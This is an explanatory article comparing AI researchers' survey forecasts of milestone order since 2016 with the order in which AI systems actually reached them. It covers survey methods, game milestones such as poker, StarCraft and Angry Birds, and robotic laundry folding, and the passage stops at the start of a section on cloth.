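# Expert predictions of the order of AI milestones compared with the actual order

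## How researchers were asked, and the order their answers gave

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) usually give dates, and dates for different tasks also imply an order. Someone who in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry by 2022 and to match the best students in a mathematics competition by 2050 believed that laundry was the easier problem for a machine. That belief could be right even if both dates were wrong.

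Since 2016 several groups have surveyed AI researchers about tasks like these, which they call milestones. Each milestone is described in a sentence or a paragraph and is specific, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, or writing an essay that would earn a high grade in a high-school history class. The combined answers give each milestone a median year, by which it has a forecast 50% chance of being feasible. The expected order sorts the milestones by median year, and the actual order sorts them by the date AI systems reached them, with the unreached ones last. A misordering is a pair of milestones whose actual order is the reverse of their expected order. The 2016 list had 32 milestones, and therefore 496 pairs that could be misordered.

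### The surveys and the people who answered

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran the first of these surveys with colleagues in May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented papers in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

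A partly overlapping team repeated the exercise in late 2019 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. The forecasting analysis used only 296 of these responses, mainly because 214 people had skipped the forecasting questions. The team also wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

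Grace and AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questionnaire. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 738 respondents in 2022 (17% of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). The sample grew partly because the organisers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and wrote to all of them instead of a random half. Payment also helped. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers ran a pilot in which they offered $50 to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand, and they paid everyone after seeing the difference in response. Both surveys repeated all 32 milestones from 2016, including any the organisers thought AI had already reached, and the 2023 survey added seven, mostly about programming and machine learning research.

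AI Impacts has published the results of a later round, from 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up a panel of experts who answer repeatedly, so that analysts can see how individuals change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the panel as a partial remedy for the weaknesses of one-off surveys. The 2016 survey remains the best starting point for comparing the expected order with the actual one, because its respondents made their predictions earliest and a decade of results has since come in.

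The respondents may not fully represent the field, because they differed from the researchers who did not respond. In 2016 they had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). In 2023, the share of respondents working in industry was 61% of the share among non-respondents. The organisers looked for signs that such differences had substantially distorted the forecasts and found none. They also described the topic vaguely in their invitations, so people with strong views about AI should not have been especially likely to respond.

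A more serious worry is that the order includes physical tasks such as folding laundry, while researchers who publish at NIPS and ICML specialize in machine learning and mostly not in robotics. Grace and colleagues raised this themselves. They pointed to a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who had asked about high-level machine intelligence, the surveys' term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Walsh's roboticists gave a median of 2065 and his other AI experts 2061, against 2057 from the machine learning researchers. Specialty made little difference on that question, but the question is very general, and roboticists may well have had different views about specific tasks such as folding laundry.

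### What the respondents had to estimate

The respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, not when a product would go on sale or a laboratory would announce a result. Grace and colleagues told respondents to treat a task as feasible once a leading, well-funded lab would need under a year to build a system that does it, whether or not any lab would want to. A task can therefore be feasible for years without any lab attempting it.

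The organisers asked the question in two ways and randomly assigned each person to one framing throughout, to limit confusion. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The 2016 paper lists 10, 25 and 50 years instead.

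The two framings are logically equivalent, since both collect three points on one curve of probability against time, but the fixed-years framing produced later forecasts in every round. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of similar size in 2019, with timelines 57% shorter under fixed probabilities.

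Other changes of wording had still larger effects. When the 2016 organisers asked when machines would do every *task* better than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. When they asked a different subset of respondents when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the forecast took 122 years to reach 50%. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 77-year difference is hard to justify. The organisers say that such sensitivity to wording counts against the accuracy of the forecasts.

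The effect of framing is less of a problem for the order than for the dates. If one framing pushes every milestone back by the same factor, the sequence stays the same. That is an idealisation, but it gives a reason to expect the sequence to be more reliable than the dates. The fixed-years framing does make near-term tasks harder to order. Its earliest date is 10 years away, so half the respondents could distinguish a task they expected in three years from one they expected in seven only by giving the nearer task a higher chance of arriving within the decade. Anyone who wrote "50%" for that first date because they were unsure produced a median of about ten years.

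### From three answers to a median year

An invented example shows how three answers turn into a date. Suppose a respondent with the fixed-probabilities framing gives some milestone a 10% chance after 3 years, 50% after 8 years and 90% after 20 years. The answers leave open what she thinks about year 5 or year 30. To fill the gaps, the analysts fit a gamma curve, which starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix its form: a shape *k*, which governs how slowly the curve gets going, and a scale *θ*, in years, which stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. The chance that the milestone is feasible within *t* years is

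F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k), the gamma function, is the constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. A computer then searches for the *k* and *θ* that make the following sum as small as possible:

[F(3) − 0.10]² + [F(8) − 0.50]² + [F(20) − 0.90]²

Values of about *k* = 2.1 and *θ* = 4.6 years fit these answers best. The resulting curve is close to what she said, giving 12% at 3 years, 48% at 8 years and 92% at 20. It reaches 50% at 8.2 years.

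A second invented respondent, who is more sceptical, gets the fixed-years framing. He gives the same milestone a 30% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 50. His curve (*k* of about 0.9, *θ* of about 34 years) crosses 50% at 20 years. The analysts average the two curves' heights at each point in time. At 11.2 years hers is at 67% and his is at 33%, so the average is 50% and the combined median is 11.2 years. This is well short of 14, the midpoint between their separate medians of 8.2 and 20, because her curve is steep where his is nearly flat. For a real milestone, the analysts combined a few dozen curves in the same way in 2016 and about 250 in 2023.

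The procedure assumes that every task will eventually be feasible, because a gamma curve always ends at 100%. In 2023 the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, and they report that the exact figure made no difference. The procedure also averages the heights of the curves. Zhang and colleagues preferred to draw one curve from the median shape and median scale of everyone's curves, arguing that outliers affect it less and that earlier research had found it more accurate. They re-analysed the 2016 answers this way to make them comparable with their own survey's. The date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved, from 2061 to 2058, but the date for a machine-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2049 to 2059. Such a large shift from a change of method is a reason to treat the latest dates on the list with some suspicion.

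The 2016 medians can also be confusing because two sets are in circulation. The paper's figures, which are also used below, combine both framings. Some people who later graded the forecasts used only the fixed-probabilities answers, which are simpler to read because respondents state the 50% year outright. Those medians are earlier because they leave out the half of the sample asked with the other framing, which gave later dates. For the school essay, the combined median is 9.6 years and the fixed-probabilities median is 7, so an essay-writing system that appeared in 2023 would be more than two years early by the combined median but on time by the fixed-probabilities one.

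### The order the 2016 answers gave

The table lists 22 of the 32 milestones, with the medians that Grace and colleagues published given as the number of years after 2016. Each calendar year is 2016 plus the median, rounded.

| Milestone | Median (years) | Calendar year | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best humans | 3 | 2019 | 39 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 | 37 |
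| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 5.6 | 2022 | 30 |
| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II | 6 | 2022 | 24 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 6.2 | 2022 | 44 |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 | 2023 | 33 |
| Answer simple factual questions, using the internet, better than an expert | 7.2 | 2023 | 46 |
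| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical human | 7.8 | 2024 | 33 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained human | 8 | 2024 | 42 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 8.2 | 2024 | 36 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 | 2024 | 35 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 2025 | 38 |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert cannot tell it from a voice actor | 9 | 2025 | 43 |
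| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 | 42 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions, using the internet, better than an expert | 9.8 | 2026 | 38 |
| Produce a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's new work | 10.8 | 2027 | 41 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | 2027 | 38 |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 2028 | 28 |
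| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 17.6 | 2034 | 42 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 33 | 2049 | 27 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 | 45 |
| Routinely prove new theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 43.4 | 2059 | 31 |

The respondents expected two games and laundry folding to come first. They expected a novel and two kinds of mathematics to come last, more than fifteen years after everything else. The physical tasks are spread across the table, with laundry third, LEGO eleventh and the 5 km race eighteenth. The respondents expected a robot that folds laundry four years before a program that writes a school essay, and a robot that runs a fast 5 km about two decades before a program that does well at the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university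 students in North America.

Between the earliest and latest milestones, many of the predictions are close together. The respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, and sixteen of the medians fall between 8 and 12 years. This bunching may partly reflect real agreement that many milestones were about a decade off, but some of it probably comes from the method, since "ten years" is a round number people tend to choose and also the first date in the fixed-years framing.

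Small differences between medians this close together mean little, especially with such small samples. If 36 people estimate the chance that a task will be achieved by a given year, and their estimates typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points, which is plausible given how widely the respondents disagreed, then the average is uncertain by roughly 5 points (30 divided by the square root of 36). If the combined curve rises by about 4 points a year around its middle, an error of 5 points shifts the median by a little over a year. The uncertainty in the difference between two medians is nearer two years. On those assumptions, the survey can't establish whether the respondents expected Python code before LEGO, or the essay before the voice recording, although it does show that they expected all four long before the Putnam.

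The organisers wanted many questions and a short questionnaire (it took about 12 minutes in 2016), so they asked each person about a few milestones chosen at random. In 2023 each person got four. In 2016 the numbers in the paper add up to roughly 1,200 estimates from 352 people, or between three and four each, with as few as 24 for a single milestone. If the software assigned the milestones evenly, only three or four people in the entire sample would have seen any particular pair, such as laundry and the essay, and even they answered the two as separate questions. No respondent set out to rank the list. The analyst assembles the expected order afterwards, by comparing one group's date for laundry with another group's date for essays.

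Ordering the tasks by each group's median is legitimate because the assignment was random, so each small group is a fair sample of the whole and its median estimates what everyone would have said. But no researcher saw the full list. One who did might have noticed that her dates implied something odd about which tasks are hard, and revised them. The expected order is therefore best understood as a combination of many separate guesses about individual tasks, and an error in it need not mean that anyone held a mistaken theory.

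The survey's organisers worded the milestones carefully. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, they tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood each one, and between rounds they made only minor edits to keep the task descriptions accurate.

### When a milestone counts as reached

Careful wording helps forecasters, but it makes their forecasts harder to check because many milestones carry conditions that are easy to forget. The laundry milestone requires speed as well as quality, and the essay has to get past plagiarism detectors. The Go milestone limits how much the program can practise. The organisers noted that AlphaGo, which had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

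Each milestone needs two dates, because a single date would either hide these conditions or depend entirely on them. The strict date is when a public result first met every condition in the survey's wording. The loose date is when a public result first showed the core ability. For example, a robot that folds shirts neatly but at a quarter of a shop assistant's pace would set the loose date for laundry but not the strict date. A milestone with no qualifying public result counts as not yet reached and goes at the end of the actual order.

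Deciding whether a milestone has been met still takes some judgement. No demonstration can fully cover "any LEGO set" or "most types of text", and it is debatable whether the Go milestone is mainly about winning or about learning from few games. The respondents already knew in 2016 that a program could beat Lee Sedol, so their estimate of 17.6 years can only have been about the limit on practice.

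The definition of feasible also biases both dates. Respondents estimated when a leading lab could do a task within a year, but the record includes only what someone did and made public. A public result can come long after the task became feasible, and the delay varies by task. Labs spend money on abilities that sell or make headlines, and few have much reason to build a system that plays Angry Birds at champion level. A milestone that looks late in the actual order may therefore have been hard for machines, or labs may not have made it a priority.

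## Games: Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft, Atari and Go

Eight of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey involve games, including the two that respondents expected first, Angry Birds and poker. The table lists each median prediction beside the dates AI systems reached the milestone, as of December 2026.

| Milestone | Median after 2016 | Loose date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, better than the best humans | 3 years (2019) | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |
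| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 years (2020) | January 2017 | July 2019 |
| StarCraft II, against the best humans | 6 years (2022) | October 2019 | Not yet reached |
| Half of all Atari games after 20 minutes | 6.6 years (2023) | Late 2021 | Not yet reached |
| All Atari games | 8.8 years (2025) | March 2020 | Not yet reached |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 10.2 years (2026) | November 2022 | Not yet reached |
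| A random new game at novice level | 12.4 years (2028) | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |
| Go, with no more practice than a human | 17.6 years (2034) | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |

By loose date, the game milestones came in nearly the expected order. Three of the eight have not been reached, so the dates settle the order of 25 of the 28 pairs. Six of those 25 pairs are out of the expected order. Angry Birds is in five of them, and the sixth is the pair of Atari milestones.

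Far fewer of these milestones have a date when their conditions are applied strictly. Levermore (2023), who graded the forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counted only poker and the explanation of moves as met by February 2023. Alexander reached the same verdicts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the same survey. Most of the other games have conditions about what the program sees or how much it practises, and meeting those conditions has proved harder than winning.

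### Poker

The milestone was to play poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Its main event is no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. The loose date is January 2017, when Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at the two-player version. The strict date is July 2019, when Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player version.

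Pluribus first works out a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing an enormous number of hands against copies of itself. It starts from random moves and uses no human games. After a hand, it calculates how much more or less one copy would have won with each alternative to its decisions. It can do this because it controls every player and can work out how the other copies would have responded. For each action in each situation, it keeps a running total of these differences, known as regret. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If calling has a total of 30, raising 10 and folding less than zero, the program calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Repeating this process gradually removes the strategy's weaknesses. The calculation took eight days on one 64-core server, which was feasible because the program treats similar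 hands as identical and considers only a few bet sizes.

During a hand, Pluribus improves on the blueprint by searching a few moves ahead. A chess program can stop its search at any position and estimate who is winning. That doesn't work with hidden cards, because the value of a position depends on how the players will act afterwards, and opponents can adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock looks as good as any other plan against someone who picks each option a third of the time, but a real opponent would soon switch to paper. Pluribus therefore assumes that, where its search stops, each player can choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. This pushes the program towards plans that an opponent can't easily exploit.

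In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won at a rate that would be high even for a professional. The organisers reset everyone's chips after each hand, whereas players in the World Series keep their gains and losses while the compulsory bets grow. But the milestone requires only play good enough to win, and the three judges whose verdicts Alexander reports all agreed that Pluribus met it. The 2016 median forecast was therefore about half a year too late, although respondents in 2022 still put the milestone five years in the future.

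### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of what their opponents do. The survey asked when an AI given a video of the screen would beat the best human players at least half the time.

The closest attempt is AlphaStar, from Google's AI company DeepMind. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing other versions of itself, gathering about 200 years of play in 14 days. In January 2019 DeepMind showed it beating two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*. The conditions favoured the program. It played only as Protoss, one of the game's three factions, and only against Protoss, while TLO specialises in another faction, according to Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft victory was as worrying as it was impressive*.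 It could also see all visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. MaNa won a live game against a new version with a similar camera restriction, but the camera may not have been the reason, since this was a single game against a different version.

Later that year AlphaStar played on the public European servers and finished within the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The top 0.15% is 135 people, and the milestone is about the best of them, so October 2019, when DeepMind published this result, is a slightly generous loose date.

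AlphaStar also never met the condition about video. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* notes that even the version with the camera restriction did not receive the pixels on the screen. It received information about the units directly from the game and sent its commands directly, so it could not misclick. Its failure to beat the very best players was a more serious gap, because DeepMind's Atari programs already learned from pixels and reading the screen would probably not have delayed the company for long.

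### Atari, Go and limits on practice

Pluribus and AlphaStar relied on far more practice than any person could manage. Several milestones rule out that much practice because they test sample efficiency, which is how little practice or data a system needs to learn a task.

The broadest Atari milestone has no such limit and requires a program to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, which beat the testers' scores on all 57 games in the standard research set. Some of those games give points only after a long series of correct moves, so a program guided only by points never earns any. Agent57 trained a range of behaviours, from ones that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations to ones that concentrated on the score, and learned during training which to use. The hardest game took nearly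 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. In 2022 DeepMind cut the amount of play needed roughly 200-fold, to around two and a half months.

Atari's console had hundreds of games, not just the 57 in the standard set, so the strict date remains open. If "all Atari games" means the standard set, both dates are March 2020, five years ahead of the forecast.

The other Atari milestone requires a program to beat human novices on half the games after only 20 minutes of play. According to the survey, DeepMind's original Atari program beat professional testers on 47% of games but used hundreds of hours of play to do it. The loose date for this milestone is based on EfficientZero, a program from late 2021 that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans with those predictions, which lets it learn more from each frame. After two hours of play per game, its median score across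 26 games was 109% of the testers' level. Two hours is six times the limit, but professional testers are a higher standard than novices. There seems to be no public test of the exact condition.

The respondents expected the 20-minute milestone about two years before the other one, but the loose dates came in the opposite order. Each median rests on fewer than 40 people, and a two-year gap is within the likely sampling error. If the gap is real, it might mean that the respondents overrated fast learning and underrated what huge amounts of practice could do.

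Go has the most demanding limit, which allows roughly as many training games as the 50,000 that Lee Sedol had played. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero came much closer to this limit in 2017, when it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. It needed 4.9 million games of self-play to do so, still about a hundred times the limit.

The method behind Pluribus can't close this gap, because it relies on using computing power to play many practice games. Simulating a game costs almost nothing, so a lab that wants to win has little reason to use fewer. The method still produces wins against top players. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. Ataraxos combined self-play with a search over likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden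 pieces. It played 163 million games against itself, more than 3,000 times the limit in the Go milestone. To meet that limit, a program would have to learn much more from each game or use knowledge from elsewhere.

It is also unclear what counts as a practice game. EfficientZero trains on its own predictions, and nobody counts that as time playing Atari. In Go the rules are simple and exact, so a game that a program simulates is identical to one it plays. Human players also read out sequences of moves in their heads, and the survey did not count those towards Lee's 50,000 games. A lab could exploit this ambiguity, but no public result through 2026 clearly meets the limit. That makes the milestone late by the fixed-probabilities median that Levermore uses (8.5 years, or around the start of 2025), but not by the combined median of 2034.

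### Unfamiliar games and explanations

To meet one milestone, a program must match a human beginner at a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a hard one, after less than ten minutes of game time. It may train on other games first. This suits general AI models, which have trained on text about thousands of games and can apply that knowledge to one they have never played. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, can follow instructions in 3D games it wasn't trained on.

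Recent results with general models suggest that the speed of a game matters a lot. Balatro, a card game built around poker hands, gives players unlimited time to think. In September 2026, a bot that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and did its calculations in Python repeatedly beat the game's hardest difficulty, which is well above novice level, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*. Arcade games have been harder for AI players. Astbury (2026), in *From 8086 to AI*, tested them on Xenon 2, a spaceship shooter from 1989. Some models running on his own computer failed to steer, and one ship was stuck against a rock for several minutes. An AI player did defeat one of the game's bosses, but network delay was a major obstacle. Pausing the game while the model thinks would remove the delay, and the milestone's wording, which counts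 only game time, does not clearly forbid it. Still, results from a few hand-picked games can't show how AI would do on a random selection, so both dates remain open.

The remaining milestone requires an AI system to explain a machine's moves, in any computer game that machines play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Alexander dates this to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The word "feels" makes the condition easier to meet, because an explanation can satisfy a layman without describing the real calculation. For example, Pluribus might raise because of regret totals from many simulated hands, and a language model could give a sensible account of the same raise in terms of bluffing. The strict date is open only because the milestone covers every game that machines play well, and nobody appears to have tested explanations across all of them, though current models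 could probably pass.

### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player clears a level by firing birds from a slingshot at structures to destroy all the pigs inside. The milestone was for AI to play new levels better than the best human players. Respondents were unusually confident about it. Those asked how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities gave it a 90% chance within six years. When Alexander graded the milestones, he found that it was the only one on the list to have missed its 90% deadline.

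The survey took the goal from AIBIRDS, a competition held since 2012 (aibirds.org). *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. A program receives screenshots of the game and chooses the angle and strength of each shot and when to trigger a bird's special ability. In each round it has 30 minutes to play eight levels it has never seen, and it can retry them in any order. It scores points for damage and for unused birds. In a separate challenge, conference attendees and the four best programs have ten minutes to play the same four new levels.

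Angry Birds is easy for people to pick up but hard for programs. Programs don't have exact values for the weight or friction of the blocks, and a small error in either can change how a tower collapses. They also have to plan several shots together. On one level in 2017, the first bird had to knock out some wooden supports so that stone blocks would fall and expose a pig to the second bird. People saw this easily, but none of the ten programs solved it, because most went straight for pigs or explosives.

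The contestants have tried three main approaches. Some programs follow rules that their designers wrote, and these struggle when a level needs a trick the designers did not foresee. Others try out shots in an internal physics simulation, which never quite matches the real game. A few learn from practice, but they have had very little material to learn from. One of these, AngryBNU, did reasonably well on the published levels but scored zero on the new ones.

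The respondents had good reason for optimism when they answered the survey. Half of the human participants beat the best Angry Birds program in 2013, and a third did in 2014. In 2015 and 2016 the best program ranked in the top eighth of the human participants. Then the organisers made the levels considerably harder. In 2017, 44 of the 45 people beat every program, and the best person scored 178,290 points against 73,540 for the best program. Much of the programs' apparent decline came from the new levels, but those levels also exposed a real weakness in planning.

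Little later evidence suggests that programs caught up. In *AI meets Angry Birds* (2019), Renz, Ge and colleagues still wondered whether AI would surpass people that year. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the organisers as saying that the best programs played reasonably well but that "none of them comes close to good human players". On *Phy-Q*, a test built from 75 types of Angry Birds level, random play scores 0 and the average person scores 100. Programs from the competition scored at most 14, according to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023).

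Progress within the competition also appears to have slowed. BamBirds, a program from the University of Bamberg (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch 2023, in *AI Birds*), has won three times. Its developers report that it cleared 99 of 131 past competition levels with five minutes for each. In the 2021 final, the newest version lost to a lightly altered copy of the 2019 version, though it had beaten that copy in the previous round.

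General AI models, which were not built to play Angry Birds, have not solved it either. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models screenshots of 34 levels and let them set the angle and power of each shot. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 14 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and 6 for random shots. Those models are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

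No leading lab appears to have published a serious attempt at Angry Birds, so these results don't show what one could achieve. The competition's entrants come mostly from universities, and much of the work on BamBirds came from student projects. *DeepPHY* has several authors who work at Alibaba, but it tested existing models and didn't try to build an expert player.

A lab could remove some of the obstacles with money. The competition's version of Angry Birds runs in real time in a web browser, and a level can take two or three minutes, so programs can't practise quickly. The best learning program that Wolter and colleagues discuss trained on about 115,000 situations and solved three of eight levels in its last contest. AlphaStar gathered 200 years of play in two weeks, which is enough time for about 42 million Angry Birds levels at two and a half minutes each. A lab could write a fast copy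 of the game and fill it with computer-generated levels. The organisers already have a clone and several level generators for a companion contest.

Wolter and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think the difficulty lies in how AI systems reason about the physical world, and that programs need to revise their model of a level when a plan fails. A program trained on a copy of the game might also fail on the original, as the simulation-based programs often did. Still, DeepMind's results in StarCraft, which has many more possible actions and an active opponent, suggest that a determined lab would probably have succeeded at Angry Birds.

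This matters because the survey asked when a leading lab could do the task within a year if it chose to. If a lab could have done it by 2019, the respondents were right, and the milestone is missing from the record because nobody devoted a year to it. If the game's physics would have been too hard for every lab, they were badly wrong. We can't tell from the public record which is true, because a lack of attempts doesn't show that a task is infeasible. With no recorded success, Angry Birds belongs at the end of the actual order, but the misordered pairs that include it are weaker evidence of what is hard for machines than misordered pairs of tasks that labs have seriously pursued.

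## Laundry, LEGO, running and other physical work

Laundry folding is a fairer test of the 2016 forecasts than Angry Birds, because well-funded companies have worked hard on it. The respondents expected AI to fold laundry before it could translate adequately, write simple Python code or write school essays. Robots now fold many kinds of clothes without help, but none has publicly matched a clothing store employee. A two-legged robot has run faster than the best human runners, a milestone the respondents expected about six years after laundry folding.

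| Milestone | Median forecast | Loose date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 5.6 years after 2016 (2022) | 2022 | Not yet reached |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 years after 2016 (2024) | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 11.8 years after 2016 (2028) | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | After 2033 (2023 survey) | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |

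### From 25 minutes a towel to 25 seconds a garment

In 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot called PR2 to fold towels it had not handled before. It folded all 50 but took about 25 minutes per towel. The respondents in 2016 could therefore have known that robots could fold towels, but it was still unclear how soon a robot could fold ordinary clothes quickly.

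In 2022, SpeedFolding, a system from Berkeley and a German university, used two arms to smooth a crumpled garment and then fold it. According to MPR News (2022), it folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems, and succeeded 93% of the time. It also handled garments of unfamiliar colours, shapes and stiffness. This is enough to set the loose date at 2022, as forecast, but at nearly two minutes per garment SpeedFolding was far too slow for the strict date.

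Newer robots are several times faster. In August 2025 the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid folding six towels in about 22 seconds each, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-powered humanoids edge closer to household chores* (2025). Towels are among the easiest items to fold because they are rectangular. In September 2026 another company, XYZ, cut the time its robot takes to fold clothing from about 50 seconds to 25 and reported a 96% success rate at the higher speed, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026).

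Some companies already sell folding robots. Dyna's robot has two fixed arms and is meant for commercial laundries and similar businesses. heise online reports that it works for more than 24 hours without human intervention and succeeded over 99% of the time in the company's own tests. Weave Robotics offers a home robot, Isaac 0, by monthly subscription. It takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold the laundry, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). The investment research firm Sacra says in *Stationary folding robot first* that remote operators still step in to help the robot in unusual cases.

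| Robot | Time | Success rate | Items | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 (2010) | 25 minutes each | 100% of 50 | Towels | Yes |
| SpeedFolding (2022) | Under 2 minutes each | 93% | Various garments | Yes |
| Figure 02 (2025) | 22 seconds each | – | Towels | Yes |
| Isaac 0 (2026) | 30 to 90 minutes a load | – | Household laundry | With remote help |
| Dyna (2026) | Slower than a person | Over 99% | Commercial laundry | Yes |
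| XYZ (2026) | 25 seconds each | 96% | Clothing | Yes |

The survey gave no time for the median employee, so it is hard to say exactly how far these robots are from the milestone. MPR News cites a dry cleaner's estimate that a person needs about 20 minutes to fold an average load. By that measure, Isaac 0 takes 1.5 to 4.5 times as long. Shop employees get more practice than most people. If one of them folds a T-shirt in 10 to 15 seconds, which is a guess, XYZ's robot is about half as fast.

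A robot no longer needs expensive equipment to fold a T-shirt. The journalist Joanna Stern had a shirt-folding robot in her house for a few days. Two people built it from a pair of arms costing about $2,000 each, a gaming laptop and some cheap webcams, and spent months training it. The robot picks up a shirt, drops it on the table, flattens it and folds it.

### How a robot model produces movements

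Most of these newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to connect pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model. It also cites a large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, in which one pretrained model, after further training, matched or beat specialist models on nearly every task.

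In *ALOE* (2026), a paper on improving such models through practice, the model gets images from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, 32 readings from the robot's own body, and the instruction "Fold the t-shirt". It outputs 14 numbers for each moment, which on a two-armed robot would typically be the target positions of six joints and one gripper per arm. It predicts 50 moments at a time, but the robot carries out only the first five before the model gets new images and predicts again. Predicting ahead keeps the movement smooth, and updating the predictions every few moments lets the robot react if the cloth slips.

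XYZ removed much of the time the robot spent waiting for predictions by having the model compute the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones. It also thinned out the recorded movements in the training data and filtered out vibrations. The robot moves quickly when its hands are travelling and slows down when they grasp or release the cloth. These changes doubled the robot's speed.

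The training recordings mostly come from people operating the robot by remote control. A general model often needs only a few hours of them to learn a new task. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 6.5 hours of demonstrations to teach a robot to fold clothes, but only about 16 minutes to teach it to pick up fruit. The researchers chose these amounts, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty, but a 25-fold difference suggests that folding clothes is harder to learn.

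Recording demonstrations on a robot is slow, so developers are looking for easier ways to get data. Some record people doing the task instead. The robot in *HoMMI* (2026) learned from 200 human demonstrations to pick up a cloth, find a bin and drop the cloth in it, and it succeeded 90% of the time. A version that used only ordinary colour images never grasped the cloth, possibly because the scene looked too different from the robot's point of view. Other teams use simulated garments. *FoldNet++* (2026) offers a large artificial dataset of T-shirts that vary in shape and pattern. Recordings from one robot can also help another. Google DeepMind (2025) found that a humanoid could do tasks that had been demonstrated only on a two-armed robot with a different body.

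### Why cloth is difficult, and what is still missing

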